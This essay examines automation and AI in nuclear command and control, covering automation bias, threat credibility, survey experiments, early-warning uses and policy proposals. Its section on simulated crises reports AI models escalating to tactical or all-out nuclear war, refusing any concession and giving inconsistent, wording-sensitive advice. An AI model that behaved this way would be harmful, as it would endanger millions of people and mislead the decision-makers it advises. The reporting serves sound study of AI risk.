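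Researchers divide the errors caused by automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. If software wrongly filtered out the signs of a real attack, no one would know to ask the president for a decision, so a promise of human control over the use of nuclear weapons wouldn't help.

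### Automation as a way to make threats believable

In both explanations, a person's freedom to refuse is valuable, but it can weaken a state's threats. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal and the other side expects a sane leader not to do it.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state could gain by limiting its own choices. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schelling also described two mountain climbers tied together. Neither could credibly threaten to jump, but one could move closer to the edge, where either might slip, until the other gave in. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

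A machine that launches automatically could serve both purposes. It would launch even if a leader would have backed down, and it might also launch by accident. Suppose a nuclear strike would be five times as bad for the target as giving way. The target should then give way if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 20%. If it believes that a leader would carry out the threat 10% of the time and a machine 90% of the time, the country making the threat would win the confrontation by switching on the machine.

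This motive for automation is missing from both explanations, and it changes the earlier comparison. If *V* is the yearly value of more believable threats, a state that otherwise cares only about errors automates when

*qmB* + *V* > *rhC*

With the earlier values and *V* at 0.001*B*, the state would accept one mistaken launch in 7,500 years, compared with one in 45,000 years without this benefit. A state that wanted its enemies to fear an accident might accept an even higher rate. The motive doesn't depend on being vulnerable to a first strike, so a state whose submarines are safe at sea could also have it.

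Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automation makes threats more believable. They ran three experiments in Britain using a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft.

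| | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Effect of automation on perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Effect on support for defying the threat | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 percentage points |
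| Effect on perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 percentage points | Up | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the human one. The study's wording made the contrast as stark as possible by stating that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later studies because a real system might include an override. In the second study, automation still made the threat more believable, but there was no longer clear evidence that it made people more willing to back down.

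The MPs' answers are harder to explain because automation made them less willing to defy Russia without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Automation was supposed to work by raising that estimate. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat was automated, or may have thought an unprecedented threat would make it easier to explain to voters why they backed down. The result could also be due to chance, given a sample of 117.

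An earlier version of the study suggests that automating a nuclear threat matters less than making it explicit. Schwartz and Horowitz also gave participants a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning and 38.5% after an explicit threat under Putin's control, and automating the explicit threat added less than one percentage point.

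In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies have also confirmed that the automatic system is on, which removes a difficulty that a real government would face. A real opponent might suspect a bluff or a hidden override, so a government would have to show that it had given up control. Perimeter could not provide such proof while the Soviet Union kept it secret.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe Perimeter as fundamentally defensive and worry more about a state using automation to protect a conquest. No state has openly tried this. If automation would bring some bargaining power, governments have given up slightly more by keeping people in control than the earlier comparison suggested. Their restraint is then better evidence that something held them back, but that could have been a principle, fear of an accident or a leader's reluctance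 to lose personal control. States can also make threats more believable while keeping a human in the decision, by putting forces on high alert or delegating authority to officers.

### What survey answers can show about leaders

The way the public responds to new information is often a reasonable guide to how officials respond. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis by Joshua Kertzer of 162 experiments run on both the public and elites. The effects went in the same direction in more than 98% of cases and were of similar size in almost 90%. But other researchers have found relatively large gaps between the two groups in their underlying support for using nuclear weapons, and the British results for automated threats also differed between them.

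Public opinion can also affect leaders directly. In experiments cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. A government might therefore promise human control because voters want it, whatever its members believe. The drone experiments suggest this pressure could weaken if voters became convinced that machines were safer.

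The nuclear experiments don't show whether people would let a machine launch their own country's nuclear weapons. British participants judged a Russian system aimed at them, so their answers measure fear of the machine, not willingness to rely on it. Schwartz and Horowitz varied who would decide but never how accurate the machine was. Nobody seems to have published a closer test, in which officials are told how often a president and a machine would each launch by mistake or respond too late, and then choose which should make their own country's launch decision.

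Even that experiment could not show why officials kept people in control during the Cold War. Survey respondents give up nothing whether they insist on a human or accept a machine. The officials had to choose among the computers of their time, work in secrecy and manage rival services, and some expected to give the orders themselves.

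## AI in nuclear warning and advice since 2025

Officials today have far better machines than their Cold War predecessors had when deciding what machines may do in nuclear forces. As far as outsiders know, no state has let AI order a launch. But US Strategic Command is adopting AI in its work, and researchers have begun testing how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises.

### What AI can improve in an assessment

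Detecting a launch suits AI best, because sensors regularly record missile tests and satellite launches that it can learn from. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several uses. Software can compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks by checking each object's speed, shape and altitude.

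These checks might have caught the false alarms of 1960 and 1983, when the moon and sunlit clouds looked like missiles. They would not have helped in November 1979 or June 1980, because those alarms began in NORAD's computers.

Deception is harder to deal with because the enemy chooses what the sensors see. If software recognises missiles by speed, shape and altitude, an enemy who learns its rules could cause false alarms with decoys that fit them or avoid detection with weapons that don't. Recordings of peacetime launches may contain few examples of such decoys or weapons.

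AI could also speed up finding an attack's size and targets. In a January 2025 debate described in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that faster pattern recognition and flight-path calculation would give the president more time to decide. On Blair's timeline, about five minutes pass between the warning teams' first report and the president's briefing. If AI cut that to one minute, the president would have about 11 minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But ground radars can't detect the missiles until they come over the horizon, at minute ten at the earliest, and AI can't change that. The president would have only satellite data during the extra minutes.

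Tracking a missile's flight path doesn't show whether it carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and states sometimes want their enemies to be unsure. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, from his 2025 confirmation as head of Strategic Command, Correll wrote that American forces should provide "strategic ambiguity regarding conventional or nuclear capabilities". If other states do the same, even perfect tracking would not answer the most important question, which is whether an attack is nuclear.

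Intent is the hardest thing to assess. Agahi points out that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat takes political and military context that AI may lack. Paul Scharre, who had led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons, argued in the debate with Mineiro that an AI might work well in peacetime but fail in its first real crisis, because it would have no nuclear war to learn from.

Human analysts have never seen a nuclear attack either, so the lack of data counts against people as well as machines. The choice between them should depend on which does better without such data.

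Several AI systems could check one another, but as with sensors, this helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two systems each wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm about one false alarm in 10,000. If they were trained on the same simulated attacks and share a fifth of their mistakes, both will confirm about one in 500. Shared mistakes seem likely, since developers may build their simulations on the same assumptions. Shanahan, quoted by the Arms Control Association, has warned that using AI to merge data from many sources "may create false confidence" in the information leaders receive.

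### What nuclear forces say they use

In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI would provide "decision advantage". The Arms Control Association notes that he also saw potential for combining conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. In January 2025 nuclear command was still off-limits to the Pentagon's AI experiments, according to Breaking Defense. Two months later Cotton told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and saw opportunities to bring it into nuclear systems (testimony reproduced in Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*).

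By March 2026 Correll was calling AI integral to the command's mission because it helped analyse and interpret "vast data streams". In August he told a conference that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while modernising its nuclear forces, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* adds that he wanted to protect the integrity of the information behind operational decisions and to coordinate autonomous systems with human control. The next month, Agahi reports, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats.

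These statements are vague. Strategic Command also plans operations and manages the military's use of the radio spectrum, so AI could be integral to its mission without being used for missile warning. Lin sees opportunities in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) gives a more cautious account of how far the Pentagon has gone. In June, Scharre and Depp revisited their 2024 article on the opportunities and risks of AI in the nuclear chain of command. They concluded that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, but that some nuclear work was continuing, such as using AI to protect command systems from cyberattack.

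*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, a September 2026 editorial from the Arms Control Association, describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command and control. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* maintains that militaries are adopting AI rapidly, but not for nuclear decisions. The disagreement is partly about terms. Shanahan separates nuclear command, the president's exercise of authority, from the many systems that support it. AI is entering the supporting systems, and the dispute is mostly about how fast.

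There is less public evidence about other countries, apart from Karakaev's 2024 remark about routine work in Russia's missile forces. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, found that official statements from other nuclear powers often present military AI as a way to help people make faster and better-informed decisions. These statements are not only about nuclear forces.

American officials have defended human control mainly by pointing to authority and responsibility. Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He also worried about errors, and Saltini and Pan quote his call for research into "emergent and unexpected behaviors" of AI models. But his promise of human authority did not depend on the findings of that research. Karakaev, by contrast, had said the technology was not yet fully worked out.

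This slightly favours the principle explanation for the United States, but much of the American wording is about political control. The Senate committee asked Correll about sole presidential authority, which it said preserved civilian control of the armed forces and allowed a timely response. He agreed that the president should keep it, and neither he nor the committee mentioned machines in that exchange. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while respecting the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). He also required the systems to be reliable and controllable, so the memorandum contains both kinds of reason.

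Outside nuclear forces, the administration has been less committed to requiring human approval. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the administration pressed the AI company Anthropic to drop requirements that kept its model Claude from powering fully autonomous weapons. The military regarded a human in the loop as an "unacceptable" delay. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Officials who weigh human approval against speed in this way could do the same for nuclear weapons if the delay seemed serious enough.

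### Tests of AI judgement in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model had to:

1. assess the situation and its opponent
2. forecast the opponent's next action
3. announce an intended action and privately choose an actual one, which could be different.

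Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described to the models only in words. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side responsible was told that it was an accident. The other side had to judge whether an attack was deliberate, a problem Lynn had raised in 1969.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models separate questions instead of running a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences to raise the pressure. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of three responses: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the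 threat or use of nuclear force.

| | Payne, February 2026 | Jensen and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Eight American and Chinese models |
| Amount of data | 21 games | 9,514 prompts, each asked five times (380,560 answers) |
| Nuclear threats or signals | By at least one side in every game | 8% to 22% of escalation answers, depending on the model |
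| Nuclear use | Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games | Under 2% of escalation answers for every model |

The gap in nuclear use is smaller than it looks, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons in each game. A model that used them on 2% of turns would do so at least once in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length. That is still far below 64%. Playing to win against an opponent that is also escalating probably accounts for some of the remaining gap.

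All-out nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's games. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. Twelve of the games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. These percentages are rough because each model took part in only 14 games, counting both sides when it played itself. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so it is impossible to isolate their effect.

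Jensen and colleagues had much more data, and found that the models often gave contradictory answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this inconsistency comes from the test, because the researchers used a setting that leaves randomness in the answers. A government could reduce the randomness, which would make the advice more repeatable but no better. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

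The advice also depended on the country and the wording. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in doctrine, but the test could not separate those from bias. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by four to eight percentage points, when the text said that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. Whoever wrote the briefing for such a system could therefore influence its recommendation without changing the facts about the attack.

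The benchmark also gives a reason for caution about using several models as independent advisers. Of the 28 possible pairs of models, 27 gave significantly different answers on escalation, but none did on whether a state should build nuclear weapons, which nearly every answer opposed. The models may all have been right, but because they almost always agree on this question, eight matching answers provide little more evidence than one.

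### Why good detection does not imply good judgement

Developers can check whether a program recognised a launch, because the launch either happened or didn't. Even if an AI passed every such test, they would have no comparable way to grade its advice on whether a state should threaten nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to score the models against, and they didn't collect answers from human experts, partly because experts often disagree.

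Assessing intent falls between the two. A forecast of what an opponent will do is eventually right or wrong, but a good average score can hide failures in the cases that matter most. In Payne's games without a deadline, the models' forecasts missed by an average of 85 to 149 points on an escalation scale that went up to 1,000. With a deadline, restrained opponents sometimes abandoned their restraint, and the forecasts failed. In one game, Claude held a commanding position on the second-to-last turn. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

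Payne concludes that the models recognised signs of danger but still predicted restraint. One example is weaker than it first appears. Gemini's assessment warned that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had apparently chosen a final nuclear warning, which the simulated accident then turned into war, so Gemini's forecast of its opponent's intention was nearly correct.

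The models' refusal to make concessions is a problem of judgement rather than prediction, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms. Better information about an opponent would improve a forecast, but it would not settle whether losing territory is better than risking nuclear war. Developers could train a model to concede more often, but someone would first have to decide how often it should.

Results like these also go out of date quickly. By August, Jensen and colleagues were testing newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne had used in February, and the main American developers have released stronger models since. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the benchmark. Because the two studies also used different formats, they can't show how much of that difference comes from the newer model.

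Jensen and colleagues call their findings snapshots of particular model versions, and note that a model given its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently. They also cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A government that kept people in control only because of results like these would have to reconsider that decision with every new model.

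### The case for an automatic response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the best-known American case for automating the nuclear response in a 2019 essay that called for a US "dead hand". They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving a president less time to recognise an attack, decide and send an order. They concluded that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack and direct US forces to carry out responses chosen in advance.

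In terms of the illustrative model, their argument is that *m*, the chance that people respond too late, is rising. But a machine can help only when the sensors detect an attack early enough for the machine to respond but too late for people. It cannot respond to an undetected stealth missile. If sensors missed half of all attacks, automation would bring half the benefit, and the machine could be allowed only one mistaken launch in 90,000 years instead of one in 45,000. Stealthier weapons therefore weaken this case for automatic launch, unless the machine waits for explosions, as Perimeter does.

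A state with submarines safely at sea also has less need to respond within minutes. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, argues that the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command but Russia does. The reliability explanation would predict roughly this for states that differ in vulnerability.

AI may change that calculation even if it doesn't improve warning. The podcast also discusses whether future AI could make the oceans transparent, leaving submarines unable to hide. The Arms Control Association warns that using AI to track nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air could make states doubt their ability to retaliate. States that have so far given up little by keeping human control would then give up more, and their choices would be better evidence of their motives.

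Support for automatic launch remains rare. Mineiro wants AI in nuclear warning, but neither side in the January 2025 debate argued for letting AI decide on a launch. One reason may be that leaders want to keep that power for themselves. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that leaders would be less willing to hand a computer this power than any other, so the Biden–Xi statement was an easy promise to make. According to AI Frontiers, authoritarian leaders are even less willing to do so, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

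A leader's wish to keep power would explain human control of nuclear launch even if nobody doubted the machines or held a principle about who should decide. This explanation is weaker for a system that acts only after the leader's death. If only the leader can switch it on, it takes no power away from them and might protect them from disloyal officers.

### A numerical limit on accidental launch

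Saltini and Pan propose judging nuclear command systems by how likely they are to cause an accidental launch, whether or not a person is in the loop. They take the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators once relied mainly on lists of required safety features, but by 1986 they had also set a target of less than one large radioactive release from an accident per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that the United States and China agree on a similar target for nuclear weapons, such as less than a one in ten million chance of an accidental launch each year.

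Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. One of Saltini and Pan's examples begins with an AI that reports a threat that doesn't exist. With illustrative numbers, the calculation might go as follows:

- The AI invents a threat once a year.
- Backup systems fail to correct it one time in 1,000.
- Officers checking the original data then miss the error one time in 100.
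- The leader then orders a launch one time in ten.

Multiplying these figures gives a rate of one accidental launch in a million years, ten times the proposed limit. If the officers read the same AI's summary instead of the original data, they might miss half of the errors that reach them, and the rate would rise to one in 20,000 years even with the same people in the loop.

This proposal turns the reliability explanation into policy. It treats a person as one safeguard among several, whose value depends on how many accidents they prevent. Saltini and Pan want several layers of protection and do not suggest removing people. But they say that without a numerical limit, promises to keep humans in the loop provide "little more than an illusion of safety". Their proposal would not rule out an automatic launch system that met the limit.

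In practice, the limit would restrict human launch decisions long before it allowed machines to make them. In the illustrative model, a president with two fully independent sensors would launch by mistake about once in 260,000 years, nearly 40 times as often as the proposed limit allows. A state that took the limit seriously would probably have to give up launch on warning.

No government could confirm the figure by experience, since that would take about 30 million years without an accident. The estimate would depend on numbers for each safeguard, and the historical record contains very little evidence of how often officers or presidents would fail. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods measure human and organisational failures poorly, that states may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, and that even the lowest achievable risk may be too high.

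It isn't always clear what should count as an accident. If an AI correctly detects a missile but wrongly reports that the launch was deliberate, and the president retaliates, the retaliation is a mistake but not an accident in the usual sense. A limit that left out such cases would miss errors about intent, which AI seems least able to prevent.

### Making human control work in practice

Other proposals start from human authority and set out what a person would need to exercise it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* lists minimum conditions, including that decision-makers know which assessments came from AI and can challenge those assessments' assumptions and stated confidence.

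The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, says AI could speed events up so much that people would need it to keep pace. It recommends regular independent reviews of the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. It also warns that older reviews assumed engineers could test a system adequately and that the system would behave largely as designed, and that these assumptions may not hold for AI.

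Most of these safeguards would appeal to a government worried only about errors, because being able to challenge an assessment is most useful when the assessment might be wrong. How much money and time a state will spend on them may be better evidence of its motives. Labelling AI-generated assessments on a screen costs almost nothing, but keeping a separate team of officers to read the raw sensor data without AI is expensive, and giving them time to disagree delays the decision. If a government kept such a team for years after the AI had clearly outperformed it, that would be some evidence that the government held a principle about who decides, although it might only want a backup in case the AI failed.

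### Assessment by machines, decision by people

So far, events fit both explanations. The principle explanation predicts that better technology will be used to inform the person who decides, which is how American officials describe their plans. The reliability explanation predicts the same for now, because nobody has shown that warning is anywhere near reliable enough for automatic launch. It also predicts that fewer people will check each alarm as the machines improve. Public statements don't show whether this has begun, because they describe what the AI does but not how many officers still do the same work.

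People could keep the formal launch decision while machines gradually take over the assessment behind it. AI would first remove false tracks, then combine the remaining data, then estimate the enemy's intent, and each step would look reasonable on its own. The Arms Control Association's September editorial describes a further step, in which commanders under pressure receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options". A president choosing from such a menu would still authorise any launch, but software would have shaped both the description of the attack and the possible replies.

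Agahi cites a conventional attack, the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The strike killed more than 150 people. AI's role in the strike is disputed, but outdated or mistaken intelligence can lead to a disastrous attack even when a person gives the order. A president with a few minutes to respond to missiles would have less opportunity to check the intelligence than officers planning a strike.

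A government that cared only about avoiding errors would have good reason to keep this arrangement for a long time. It could hand each part of the assessment to AI once the AI did it better than people, and keep the president as a last check because a mistaken launch would do so much harm. A government that held on principle that a human should decide would also keep the president, but would have to make sure the president could reach a different conclusion from the AI. The two governments would look the same from outside on the day of a launch order. They would differ in whether officers could still see the original data, whether any of them had practised assessing it without AI, and what happened to their warning if they disagreed with the AI.
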